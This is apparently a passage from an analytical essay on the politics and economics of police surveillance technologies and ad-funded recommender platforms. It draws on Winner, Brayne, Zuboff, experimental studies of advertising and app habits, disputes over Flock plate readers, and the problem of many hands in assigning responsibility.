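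Officers' decisions also affect later searches. Gatlin was in the St. Louis database because of earlier arrests for traffic violations and a burglary charge that prosecutors had dropped. A wrongful arrest can likewise leave a photograph or report for other officers to find. Payne (2026) reports in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* that a police report on an innocent man in Jacksonville, Florida, still existed after a judge ordered it expunged.

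The evidence that officers' responses matter is stronger than the evidence about the people they watch. Controlled experiments show that an earlier decision influences people who compare faces, and court records show that police have made arrests based on such comparisons. How often this happens is unknown, because most American police departments don't have to disclose their searches. For people under surveillance, there is good evidence that cameras reduce some kinds of crime, moderate evidence that the 2013 disclosures discouraged reading and searching, and only suggestive evidence that fear of leaving a record keeps people away from hospitals and banks. If police introduced live face recognition in randomly chosen places, researchers could measure how people respond by comparing who attends clinics, places of worship and protests before and after.

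## Political relations in police surveillance

The evidence on crime forecasts and face searches mostly concerns how people and machines work together, which is the coupling sense of "socio-technical". Leslie and colleagues apply the relational sense, which is about power, to police surveillance, and in doing so they combine three claims that are easier to test separately.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
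|---|---|---|
| Choice claim: adopting a surveillance technology is a political choice | Somebody with authority had other options, which would have given power or protection to different people | The options differed only in price or reliability |
| Inequality claim: its effects fall unequally because of earlier choices about whom to police | People who behave alike face different treatment, and earlier decisions explain the difference | The difference disappears once researchers allow for conduct |
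| Power claim: it changes the relation between people and those in power | Officials can do something to people that they could not do before, or people gain or lose a way to object | Officials do what they did before with newer equipment |

Any of these claims can be true without the others. A city that photographed every car at every junction and treated all drivers alike would give officials new power without unequal effects. A police force that scanned its paper files might preserve an old inequality while barely changing what officers can do.

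### Winner and the low bridges

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) defines politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within those arrangements. He considers it obvious that technology and politics affect each other, and argues further that some devices have political properties themselves. A device's design can settle a dispute in a community, or the device may require a certain political order, or at least suit it far better than others. For example, Winner thinks any state with an atom bomb needs a strict chain of command to control it.

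Winner's best-known example is a set of about 200 low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, near New York. Robert Moses, who directed much of the region's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, supposedly told his engineers to build them too low for buses, which were twelve feet tall. Poor and Black New Yorkers mostly travelled by public transport, so the bridges would have made it harder for them to reach Moses's public park at Jones Beach.

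Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, traces Caro's evidence to two interviews, with an engineer who had worked for Moses and a planner who had measured some bridges and drawn his own conclusion. Joerges adds that American parkways generally excluded buses and lorries anyway, and that people could reach the beaches by other routes. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, notes that a bus company published a timetable for Jones Beach in 1937.

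The historian Thomas Campanella later compared the bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on other parkways of the time. According to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, Moses's were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives their average clearance on the eastbound side as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet. The bridges seem to have been unusually low, but the evidence that Moses meant them to exclude anybody is weak. They probably kept out few people beyond those already excluded by the ban on buses.

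Joerges concludes more generally that power lies in authorisation, meaning the recognised rights to use and control a thing, and not in its physical form. The bus ban fits this well, but even without it, twelve-foot buses could not have passed under the bridges. Winner also points out that buildings, buses and pavements kept many disabled people out of public life, mostly because designers had neglected them. Joerges accepts that form can constrain people in "the most trivial senses", but a flight of steps that stops a wheelchair user who has every right to enter is hardly a trivial constraint.

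Winner's argument doesn't depend on the bridges, because he also uses the case of Cyrus McCormick II, a Chicago manufacturer. In the 1880s McCormick spent about $500,000 on moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost. He abandoned them after three years, but by then they had helped him destroy the skilled workers' union. Efficiency can't explain the purchase, so the case is good evidence of a political choice.

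The mechanical tomato harvester had political effects that no one had planned. In California, the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. Only large farms could use such an expensive machine, and Winner cites an estimate that mechanisation had eliminated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s.

Anyone investigating police surveillance needs separate evidence about what people intended, what the equipment makes possible, what the rules allow and what happens as a result. Joerges's emphasis on authorisation fits police databases better than bridges because an administrator can change who has access to a database without rebuilding anything.

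### Inside the Los Angeles police

The sociologist Sarah Brayne spent two and a half years researching the Los Angeles Police Department for *Big Data Surveillance* (Brayne, 2017). The study draws on interviews and observations with 75 people, including patrol officers, detectives and civilian analysts. Some divisions adopted new software while she was there, so she could watch their work change.

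The department had several reasons for adopting these tools. After scandals in the 1990s, it operated from 2001 to 2009 under an agreement with the federal Justice Department that required the police to have a data system for monitoring their own officers. A later California law made local agencies responsible for about 500 more released prisoners each month in Los Angeles County, and the agencies wanted to rank these people by risk. Suppliers also created demand. At industry conferences, Brayne saw sales staff demonstrate a product's military use and then ask police whether they would like something similar.

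This supports the claim about choice, because the department had other options and its staff knew it. One civilian employee told Brayne that perhaps the department shouldn't collect consumer data or everybody's Twitter posts. In a later book, Brayne described the department's whole chain of technology use as "mired in discretionary choices" (quoted in Impact of Social Sciences Blog's *Book Review*, 2020).

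The best evidence for the inequality claim comes from Operation LASER, a programme that began in 2011 and scored people by risk. A person received five points each for a violent criminal history, a known gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. Each contact with police added another point. An officer explained that being stopped for jaywalking one day and for failing to signal a turn the next would add two points. Ten such stops would add as many points as a violent criminal history and a handgun arrest combined.

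The department used this points system in a poor division with a long history of high crime. Two men with the same record could be treated differently because only one lived there. The department also put plate readers in areas with more crime, so drivers who lived there were more likely to appear in the data. Brayne did not measure how much either practice changed people's chances of arrest. Residents of high-crime areas also have the most to gain if the tools work, so unequal attention is not necessarily unfair.

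Brayne found that some tools changed police power much more than others. She considered the points system and crime forecasts largely older practices in numerical form. Automatic alerts were a moderate change, because officers no longer had to search for a person to learn where that person was. The greatest changes came from including people in police databases who had never had contact with the police, and from combining police records with data that other institutions had collected for their own purposes.

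The department used software from Palantir, an American data company, for much of this. An officer could select a man with a high score, see a chart of his relatives, lovers, colleagues, cars and phones, and request an alert whenever one of these people came into contact with the police. More than 1,300 people in the region had been trained to use the software. One detective checked how often other officers had searched for a name, on the theory that innocent people attract few searches. He told Brayne, "Just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught." An earlier search could become a reason for suspicion, and the person would probably never learn of it.

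Officers avoided some surveillance through their union, while the people on the charts had no comparable way to refuse it. Police cars carried devices that could report their location every five seconds, but union representatives objected and the devices stayed off.

Brayne's research is strong evidence of what the tools allowed officers to do and how the department chose them. It covers one department and can't establish how often officers used each tool or with what results.

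### Flock and who else can search

In July 2026 the Los Angeles police dropped their contract with Flock Safety, an American company that supplies licence-plate readers to police. Curl (2026), in *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*, cites an ACLU count of more than 55 localities that had ended Flock contracts in the previous year. These localities were concerned that federal immigration officials had access to the data.

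Flock's customers can share their plate records with other police forces, so a local decision to install cameras can affect people far away. Suppose 100 towns each let the other 99 search their records, which makes 100 × 99 = 9,900 permissions. If one town leaves, 99 × 98 = 9,702 permissions remain, a loss of only 2 per cent. The town's residents are still recorded when they drive through the other 99 towns, where they can't vote.

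A council that buys cameras to find stolen cars also decides, perhaps without debating it, which outside agencies may search the records. A driver who once had to think only about the local police may now be visible to an agency with different aims. In *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, written for the ACLU of Massachusetts, Epstein (2026) argues that federal agencies often benefit when local police expand their surveillance. Techdirt, a persistent critic of Flock, says police have used the company's system to track women seeking abortions and to keep watch on former wives. To learn how common such searches are, researchers would need search logs that record the true reason for each search.

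The inequality claim depends on evidence about whom officers search for as well as where the cameras are. If immigration agents have access to the data, a camera on an ordinary road poses a greater risk to a driver without legal status than to a citizen in the next car. The camera records both cars in the same way, and the difference in risk comes from immigration law and how the government chooses to enforce it.

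Shared networks also make it harder to tell who is in control. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compare Flock's plate readers with five other state systems, including ones in China and Russia. They conclude that fragmented systems can escape oversight and become entrenched because accountability is spread among so many parties. This seems to fit a plate network in which one body owns the cameras, another searches the records and a third makes the arrest. The study compares how governments build and run these systems, not how much harm they do, so it does not show that the American and Chinese systems are equally repressive.

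Opposition to Flock grew rapidly in 2026. Secure Justice, a group that campaigns against surveillance, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped the company since 2021, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Ninety did so in August 2026 alone, compared with 124 from 2021 to July 2026. The critics include libertarians as well as civil liberties groups. In *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, a Cato Institute commentary, Bondank (2026) warns that the company has built a system that can track dissenters.

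Some cities that left Flock have switched to other plate reader companies that privacy experts consider no better, according to *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (Diaz, 2026). The number of cancelled contracts is therefore a better measure of distrust in Flock than of any fall in surveillance.

At the start of December 2026, Flock cut nearly 400 jobs, 28 per cent of its workforce, after growing more slowly than it had expected. It also promised new safeguards, as ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) reports. *Flock lays off 28% of staff, announces anti-abuse camera tech* (DiRienzo, 2026) describes these as technology to prevent abuse of the cameras. Flock Safety says in *An Important Update on Our Team* that it will concentrate on drones, "responsible LPR" (licence-plate reading) and community safety.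 It is too early to know whether the safeguards will reduce misuse.

### Merged feeds and a private network

Some legal scholars think the argument over plate readers overlooks more powerful tools. NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) describes Axon Fusus, software that lets police see many data feeds on one screen. The feeds can come from plate readers, body cameras, emergency calls, gunshot detectors and the security cameras of businesses that agree to take part. Just over 100 American law enforcement agencies had adopted Fusus in 2024, and its owner, Axon, says the number has since more than doubled.

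Merging the feeds lets a police force watch more people, even if its officers could already look at each feed, because the effort of searching used to limit how many they could watch. A police captain in Oklahoma City told NPR that without software that merges them, his analysts might have to use 40 different systems. If checking each system took three minutes, an analyst would need two hours to look up one person and could look up four people in an eight-hour day. If one search of the merged data also took three minutes, the analyst could look up 160.

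Artificial intelligence can reduce the work further. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes how police could use it to analyse hours of protest footage in minutes and identify a participant long afterwards. This supports the power claim as far as it concerns what police can do. Establishing whether police now search for more people, or only find the same suspects faster, would require records of use, which the officers' own accounts do not include.

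The Marshall Project, a news organisation that covers criminal justice, reported in June 2025 that police in New Orleans had received alerts from a privately run camera network. Project NOLA, a local non-profit, used face recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist and notified officers of possible matches. A 2022 city ordinance had restricted police use of face recognition mainly to searches for suspects in violent crimes. The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025 to make sure they complied with the law.

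In New Orleans, the operator was a private body, the users were police officers, and the subjects were passers-by. The case complicates the choice claim, because the council had made a political choice about face recognition and the alerts let officers bypass it. It also supports Joerges on authorisation, because the pause ended officers' permission to receive the alerts but did not change what the cameras could do.

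### The case for the tools

Police can point to crimes that these tools helped them investigate. A Los Angeles sergeant told Brayne about a body left in a remote place near a tourist attraction that had a plate reader. Three cars had passed at the relevant time, from Utah, New Mexico and Compton, a city near Los Angeles. Detectives assumed the Compton car was most likely to be involved and found that its owner belonged to a gang at war with the victim's. They obtained a warrant, searched the car and arrested a suspect. Without the plate reader they might have had no lead, although they also relied on a gang database and a guess about which car mattered.

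In South Carolina, a sheriff's lieutenant told NPR that Fusus helped his office find a man who had shot an officer and fled. Even critics accept some of these benefits. According to a review of Brayne's book in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, she saw many cases in which tools such as plate readers were "plainly useful", although police themselves complained of "data greed". Epstein concedes that some of the tools have valid uses with proper safeguards.

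These examples do not show how many more crimes police solve overall. The usual measure is the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that police count as solved, normally because they have arrested somebody. In a 2024 study written by its own employees, Flock estimated that its technology helped solve about 10 per cent of reported crime in the United States. 404 Media reported that an academic who had overseen the study later had concerns about it.

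Counting the cases in which police used a tool can greatly exaggerate its effect. Suppose a force has 1,000 car thefts a year and clears 100 of them. It buys plate readers, and the next year it clears 130 out of 1,000, using plate searches in 60 of those cases. The force cleared only 30 more thefts than before, half the number that counting cases would credit to the plate readers. If similar forces without plate readers also cleared 20 more, the best estimate of the plate readers' effect is 10 thefts, or one percentage point on the clearance rate.

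Public support is also hard to measure. Rueter (2026) reports in *Why Flock Safety Finds Itself in a Surveillance Backlash* that Flock's plate readers have many supporters despite the controversy. Flock said in 2025 that it served more than 5,000 communities, so the 214 that Secure Justice counted would be roughly 4 per cent. But officials sign the contracts, often with little public discussion. Residents who approve of using the readers to find stolen cars may also not approve of sharing the records with federal agents.

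These benefits are consistent with both the choice claim and the power claim. A political choice can be a good one, and people may willingly give police more power to catch a murderer. A council that refuses to buy plate readers also makes a political choice, and the people it harms may mostly be victims of crimes that the cameras would have helped to solve.

### Does the relational sense exclude anything?

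The main objection to the relational sense is that it applies to nearly everything. Albert Cherns, who set out principles for socio-technical design in the 1970s, made a similar point about the older use of the term. He wrote that all organisations are socio-technical systems, but that this is "no more than a definition, a tautology" (quoted in Morris, 2009, *Socio-Technical Systems in ICT*).

Cherns was writing about organisations, which all have people and equipment. The relational sense is even broader. Leslie and colleagues define a system as socio-technical if its existence, implementation or effects involve political, economic or social relations. Even a pencil qualifies, because somebody made it for wages. The definition might exclude an object that someone made alone for their own use, but it excludes too little to help distinguish a police database from most other technology.

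So police surveillance is socio-technical in the relational sense, but we learn almost nothing about it from that description. Defenders of the term can answer that it is meant to prompt a question, not to classify systems. An engineer who tests only how accurately a camera reads licence plates may never ask who can search the results, and the term is a reminder to ask.

This defence works if the question asked about each system can have different answers. "Does this system involve political relations?" is a poor question because the answer is almost always yes. "Does it let officials do something to people that they could not do before?" is better. Within the same police department, Brayne found that the answer was mostly no for crime forecasts and yes for merged data. Winner similarly sets aside the obvious fact that technology affects politics and examines what particular designs do. The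 drawback of this defence is that "socio-technical" then describes a way of investigating things, so the label doesn't distinguish a licence-plate reader network from a pencil.

Another defence of the relational sense is that it comes in degrees. Almost every technology involves relations of power, so it is pointless to say that one does. But some change those relations far more than others, and it may be useful to say how much. Brayne ranks the Los Angeles practices in this way, from the points system, which changed little, to the merging of data from separate institutions, which changed a great deal.

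Such comparisons are harder when they combine different claims. The points system could lead to repeated stops for a small number of people in one division. Plate readers record many more drivers, most of whom will never notice any effect. The plate readers are more political if measured by the number of people affected, but the points system may be more political if measured by the effect on each person. There is no obvious way to weigh a police stop against a stored photograph of a car, so a single score for how political a system is would hide the disagreement between the two measures.

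Both defences therefore work best when people replace the general label "socio-technical" with one of the three narrower claims. A council considering plate readers would learn more from another city's search logs, which could show who looked up whose car and why, than from hearing that the readers are socio-technical.

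## Economic relations in recommending and policing

A video site is free to viewers because advertisers pay to reach them. A police force buys surveillance tools with public money, and its suppliers want it to renew their contracts. In both markets, the people whose behaviour the system records are mostly not the ones paying for the system.

### From viewing time to revenue

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that two factors drive its revenue: how engaging its services are and how well it turns engagement into money.

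The ranking score keeps people on the page. Time spent on Instagram grew by at least 10 per cent in a year, which Meta attributes largely to better recommendations. Longer visits leave room for more advertisements, and Meta also adjusts how many it shows and where.

Whenever there is room for an advertisement, software holds an auction. The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* lists three inputs: the advertiser's bid, the likelihood that the person will respond, and the quality of the advertisement. Roughly,

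total value = bid × predicted chance of a response + quality.

Leaving quality aside, a shoe shop that bids $20 for a purchase from someone with a 1 per cent chance of buying scores $0.20. A travel company that bids $30 but has only a 0.5 per cent chance of a sale scores $0.15 and loses, despite the higher bid.

Meta then records the response. Many advertisers put a small piece of code on their websites that reports purchases to Meta, which trains its models on these reports. If better predictions help Meta find a viewer with a 1.5 per cent chance of buying shoes, the same space is worth $0.30 to the same shop. Meta says that new models raised clicks on Facebook advertisements by 8.3 per cent and conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) by 15.7 per cent.

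In the third quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion revenue, as EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports. Meta showed 10 per cent more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 14 per cent more for each. Since 1.10 × 1.14 is about 1.25, the two changes account for nearly all of the 26 per cent growth in advertising revenue. Meta did not say how much of the growth came from AI.

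The revenue from each person is small. In the second quarter, Meta earned $59.4 billion from advertising and had 3.6 billion daily users, so it earned $16.50 per user, or about 18 cents a day.

### Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism

Shoshana Zuboff, a social scientist at Harvard Business School, gave this kind of business its best-known name in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Her theory is a chain of claims:

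1. Companies record more about people's behaviour than they need to improve their services. Zuboff calls the excess "behavioural surplus", and thinks Google discovered its value in the early 2000s, when it began using search records to target advertising.
2. Companies turn the surplus into "prediction products", which estimate what people will do.
3. They sell these products to businesses that want to know or influence what people will do.
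4. Competition for more reliable predictions leads companies to collect more kinds of data, and eventually to modify behaviour, because the safest prediction is one that the company can make come true.
5. This gives companies a new kind of power, which threatens personal autonomy and democracy.

Companies could do everything in the first three claims without the last two being true.

The first claim is broadly right, although the line between surplus and other data is hard to draw. Meta is building models that will choose both ordinary posts and advertisements, so a single record of what someone watched could both improve her feed and help sell her something. The second and third claims are only loosely true. Advertisers on Meta bid for clicks or sales, not for forecasts about particular people. Meta keeps its forecasts and uses them to pick the audience.

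The fourth claim resembles a result in performative prediction that a model can reduce its error by making a viewer more predictable. The result shows a possible incentive, but not that any company acts on it or succeeds.

### Market power as a rival explanation

Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital rights campaigner, argues in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff takes the companies' sales talk too seriously. A company can show expectant parents an advertisement for cots by finding out who they are, without controlling their minds. He thinks the companies' power comes mainly from monopoly. They bought their competitors, made it hard for users to leave, and faced little resistance from regulators.

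American courts have given this explanation mixed support. In 2025 one federal judge found that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising technology market. Another ruled that Meta had no monopoly in personal social networking, partly because it competes with TikTok and YouTube for people's time.

Doctorow's explanation seems to account better for why advertisers and users have few alternatives. It explains less well why feeds are hard to put down, because companies that compete for attention also have a reason to make them that way. The two explanations can also be combined, since a company with more data may be harder to compete with.

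### How much targeted advertising changes behaviour

Critics such as Tim Hwang, in *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020), argue that online advertising works much less well than its sellers suggest. To measure an advertisement's effect, an advertiser has to compare people who could see it with similar people who couldn't. If 20 in every 1,000 people in the first group buy the product and 15 in every 1,000 in the second do, the advertisement caused only 5 of the 20 sales. Software that gets better at finding people who were about to buy anyway will record more sales without changing what anybody does. So Meta's 15.7 per cent rise in conversions is not, by itself, evidence of greater influence.

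Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015) tested the effect of search advertising at eBay. When the company stopped paying for advertisements that appeared when people searched for its name, 99.5 per cent of the visits those advertisements had brought came through free links instead. These people were already looking for eBay, so a little-known shop may gain more from search advertising.

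Simple counting can also make advertising look less effective than it is. According to the trade site PPC Land, Meta says that advertisers who credit sales by fixed rules instead of running experiments typically undervalue its advertisements by 31 per cent, though Meta has a commercial interest in this claim.

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence from live campaigns on Meta. "Offsite" data record what people do on other companies' websites and apps. The researchers randomly prevented some users from seeing each campaign, which let them count only the customers it had added. They then delivered a small part of the same campaigns using only data from Meta's own services, again withholding the ads from some users at random.

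Wernerfelt and colleagues estimate that losing offsite data would raise the median cost of an additional customer from $38.16 to $49.93. Advertisers also gained more long-term customers per dollar with the data, and losing the data would hurt small advertisers most. Two of the four researchers worked for Meta at the time. Meta could review the paper for confidential information but could not block publication over its findings.

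This is good evidence that tracking people across the web makes advertising more effective, but much weaker evidence of control. At an illustrative price of $10 per 1,000 showings, a cost of $38.16 per customer means that an advertisement is shown about 3,800 times for each customer gained. Most of the effect also remains without the offsite data, although Meta still has the data it records on its own services.

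A small influence can matter when it reaches enough people. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a message that encouraged voting and included pictures of friends who said they had voted. Robert Bond and colleagues (2012) estimated that the message produced about 340,000 extra votes, most of them because friends influenced one another. Zuboff treats this experiment as a sign of what platforms can do. The message changed the behaviour of well under 1 per cent of those who saw it, but elections are sometimes decided by smaller margins.

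### What free services are worth to users

Zuboff's critics can also point out that people seem to value the services they get. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* reports large gains from various digital services, measured by how much money people would accept to go without them.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used the same approach on Facebook, where a random group of users had seen few or no advertisements for up to nine years. Among 53,166 participants, the median user wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook for a month. People who saw advertisements valued the service about as much as those who didn't, and the sample was large enough to rule out advertising lowering the median valuation by more than about a tenth. Either people don't mind the advertisements much, or finding useful products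 makes up for the annoyance.

More than half of the researchers worked for Meta. The experiment removed only advertisements. Both groups still had feeds that Facebook ranked for engagement, so the experiment can't show what people lose or gain from the methods used to keep them on Facebook.

A more basic difficulty is that the payment someone demands is a good measure of benefit only if her use reflects what she wants and other people's choices don't distort the amount she demands. Two experiments tested these assumptions.

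### An experiment on habit and self-control

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song use "addiction" in an economist's sense, which combines habit formation and a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means that the person uses it more than they would have chosen in advance.

In 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones to record time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They then randomly assigned people to two interventions.

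The first was a temporary payment. For three weeks, some participants could earn $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use. During that time, they used the six apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, or 39 per cent less. After the payments stopped, the difference was 19 minutes a day for the first three weeks and 12 minutes for the next three. Because participants were no longer being paid to cut back, the lasting effect suggests that their habits had weakened.

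The researchers had announced the payment three weeks before it began. Someone who understood her own habits would have started cutting down at once to make the paid weeks easier. Participants hardly did so, which suggests that people give little thought to how habits form.

The second intervention let people set daily time limits for each app, with any change taking effect the next day. Although nobody paid them to use the limits, their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. This is evidence of self-control problems, because a person who already spends as long on her phone as she wants has no reason to restrict herself tomorrow.

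Allcott and colleagues put these results into a mathematical model of how habits and temptation affect use. The model implies that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, cause 31 percent of use. This figure is a share of the time spent, not the share of users who are addicted.

The effects of the payments and limits are more certain than the 31 per cent figure, which depends on the model. The participants were volunteers willing to install a tracking app, and they took part early in the pandemic. Web browsing also covers more than social media. The experiment didn't vary how the apps ranked posts, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from recommendations rather than, say, having a phone within reach. But advertisers pay the same for a minute of viewing whether or not the viewer would rather have spent it elsewhere.

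### When people stay because others do

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked whether people might willingly use a platform they wish didn't exist. A student who leaves TikTok while her friends stay may miss jokes, news and invitations, but she would miss less if they all left together.

The researchers asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They also asked how students valued a deactivation that included both them and other students at their university. The answers could affect what students were paid and whose accounts the researchers deactivated, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

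In a 2023 draft, Bursztyn and colleagues reported these averages for users of each platform:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |

By the first measure, TikTok benefits its users. By the second, it harms them. Let W(own, others) be a student's wellbeing in dollars, depending on whether she and the others are in or out. Then

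W(in, in) − W(out, in) = 59

W(in, in) − W(out, out) = −28.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives W(out, out) − W(out, in) = 87, so being off TikTok is worth $87 more to the average user when everyone else is off it too. The standard measure counts the pain of exclusion as a benefit of the product, even though the product's popularity causes that pain.

Individual choice is therefore a poor measure of welfare here. Each student who stays decides sensibly given what the others do, but none can choose the outcome she prefers. A platform could have billions of daily users whether they enjoyed it or felt trapped by it, so the number alone is not evidence of either. The $31.95 that Facebook users demanded has the same weakness, because they named that sum while the others were staying.

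Not everyone was trapped. In the draft, 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users would have been better off without the platform, but many others valued it. College students also probably care more than most adults about what their peers use. And a four-week break is different from abolishing the platform, since students who lost TikTok for good might move together to something similar and be no freer.

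The trap doesn't depend on behaviour modification in Zuboff's sense. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that luxury brands can create one too, if people who don't own them lose status. A recommender could strengthen the trap by making the platform a bigger part of social life, but the experiment did not test this.

### How companies sell surveillance to the police

Police forces are customers in a different market. In *The Undue Influence of Surveillance Technology Companies on Policing* (2017), law professor Elizabeth Joh challenges the assumption that the police control their own investigative tools. Private companies create and sell many of these tools and often keep some control over them after the sale. Her examples are stingrays, body cameras and data software.

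A stingray imitates a mobile phone mast, so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal where they are. American police who bought one had to sign secrecy agreements with the FBI, which worked with the main manufacturer, Harris Corporation. Some agreements required police to seek the dismissal of a criminal case if the FBI asked, rather than reveal how the device worked. Defendants who were not told about a search could hardly challenge it. The FBI shared responsibility for this secrecy with the company, but the terms of a purchase still limited what a court could learn.

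Joh explains in *Police Surveillance Machines* that demand for police body cameras rose sharply in 2015 after widely shared incidents of police violence. Supporters hoped that recordings would make officers more accountable. In 2017 the biggest supplier, Taser, renamed itself Axon and offered every American police officer a free camera with a year of free online storage. When the year ended, forces that had accepted would have to pay for the storage, which by then would hold evidence they needed for trials.

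Axon also sells multi-year plans that bundle cameras, stun guns, storage and software at a price per officer. These plans can save a police force money and spare it from making incompatible products work together, but they also make it expensive to replace one part. The ACLU warns that moving police data into corporate cloud services gives companies live remote control over equipment after a community has installed it.

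A police force can become dependent on a supplier when switching would cost more than it saves. In an invented example, a competitor offers to do the same job for $80,000 a year less, which would save the force $400,000 over five years. But moving its old recordings and retraining officers would cost $500,000. The force stays, and its present supplier can keep charging more than the competitor. The longer the force stays, the more recordings it will have to move if it switches later.

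New York's police had a related problem with Palantir, whose software the Los Angeles police also use. BuzzFeed News reported that when the department decided to stop using the software in 2017, it and Palantir disagreed over whether the company had to hand over its analysis in a format other software could read. A police force that owns its records may still lose the links between them that its staff spent years creating.

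*The Harms of Police Surveillance Technology Monopolies* argues that companies are racing to build a dominant platform for managing all of a police department's data, which it treats as a further danger beyond the influence of any single tool. Axon bought VieVu, a competing maker of body cameras, in 2018. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, challenged the purchase in 2020 but dropped the case three years later.

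A city council's vote against a surveillance contract may not end it. In May 2025, Denver's council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension for Flock's licence-plate readers. The mayor's office kept the cameras running while a task force reviewed them, according to Lipton. Lipton also warns that police technology companies increasingly offer features free at first and charge subscriptions later. A trial needs less scrutiny than a purchase, but once officers rely on a tool, removing it can look like a cut to public safety.

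Police forces and cities can still drop a supplier. New York left Palantir, and many cities have cancelled Flock contracts, sometimes because of disputes over who could search the data. Few forces could build such tools themselves, and a specialist company may maintain them better. *The Corporate Shadow in Democratic Policing* (Joh, 2021) focuses on democratic control, because a company's decisions about what its product records, stores and reveals can become police practice without residents or their representatives ever discussing them.

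### Who pays, who is observed and who can leave

| | Recommender platforms | Police technology |
|---|---|---|
| What the company sells | Access to people likely to respond to advertising | Equipment, storage and software |
| Who pays | Advertisers, while users give their time and data | Taxpayers, through police budgets |
| Whom the system observes | Users, and visitors to advertisers' websites | Suspects, officers and anyone who passes a camera |
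| Who can leave | Users one at a time, at a social cost; advertisers more easily | Police forces, at a cost; the people observed mostly can't |

Zuboff's theory fits the second market less well. A company that sells subscriptions to plate readers earns the same whether or not the cameras change anybody's behaviour, as long as the police keep renewing. It has less reason to hold people's attention and more reason to persuade police chiefs that the product works.

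A platform also needs the people it observes to keep coming back. If its feed becomes unpleasant enough, some will leave and advertising revenue will fall, although habit and the fear of missing out weaken this pressure. A driver who dislikes plate readers can't put this pressure on the company that supplies them, because she isn't its customer and may have to give up her car to avoid the cameras.

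However, residents can leave together, unlike the students on TikTok, because a city council can end a contract for everyone at once. Denver's experience suggests that this works only if the council's vote leads to the cameras being switched off.

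## Who is responsible and what can be changed

Everyone who helped put Robert Williams in custody in Detroit could point to somebody else. The software had only listed similar faces. The examiner had warned that her choice was not a positive identification, and the detective also had a witness. The sergeant, prosecutor and magistrate relied on what the detective wrote. People can make similar excuses for a harmful feed. Engineers can say that the ranking follows what viewers click on, viewers can say that they click on what the site shows them, and creators can say that they post what the ranking promotes.

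When many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to say which of them is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. She added that people blame the computer or treat software faults as unavoidable, and that companies claim ownership of their software while denying liability for it.

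Responsibility is harder to assign when no part of a system produces the harm alone. Suppose a teenager sleeps badly if she spends more than an hour on her phone after midnight, and three apps each keep her on it for 40 minutes. If any one of them shut down at midnight, she would still spend 80 minutes on the other two. Each company can truthfully say that she would have slept badly even without its app. Holding a company responsible only if the harm would not have happened without it would therefore excuse all three, even though their apps together caused her to sleep badly.

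### Control, benefit and foreseeability

One answer is that responsibility falls on whoever could have made the system work differently. On a platform, this is mainly the company. A viewer can close the app but can't change how much a predicted reply counts in the ranking. In policing, control is more divided. A supplier writes the matching software, commanders decide what evidence an arrest requires, and a detective decides whether to check an alibi. The officers who realised that Williams was the wrong man said they had no authority to release him, so by this standard they were less responsible than the people who set the rules. A company can be responsible for the conditions it sets even though nobody controls exactly which post will spread or which song will become a hit.

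Another answer is that those who benefit from a system should pay for its harms, since otherwise they have little reason to reduce them. This again places responsibility on the platform and, to some extent, its advertisers. Suppliers profit from police technology, but the public also benefits if it helps to catch criminals, and taxpayers usually pay the compensation for a wrongful arrest. Benefit may be a fair basis for sharing costs, but it is a poor guide to fault. For example, a shoe shop that advertises on Instagram gains when users stay longer, but it has no say in how posts are ranked.

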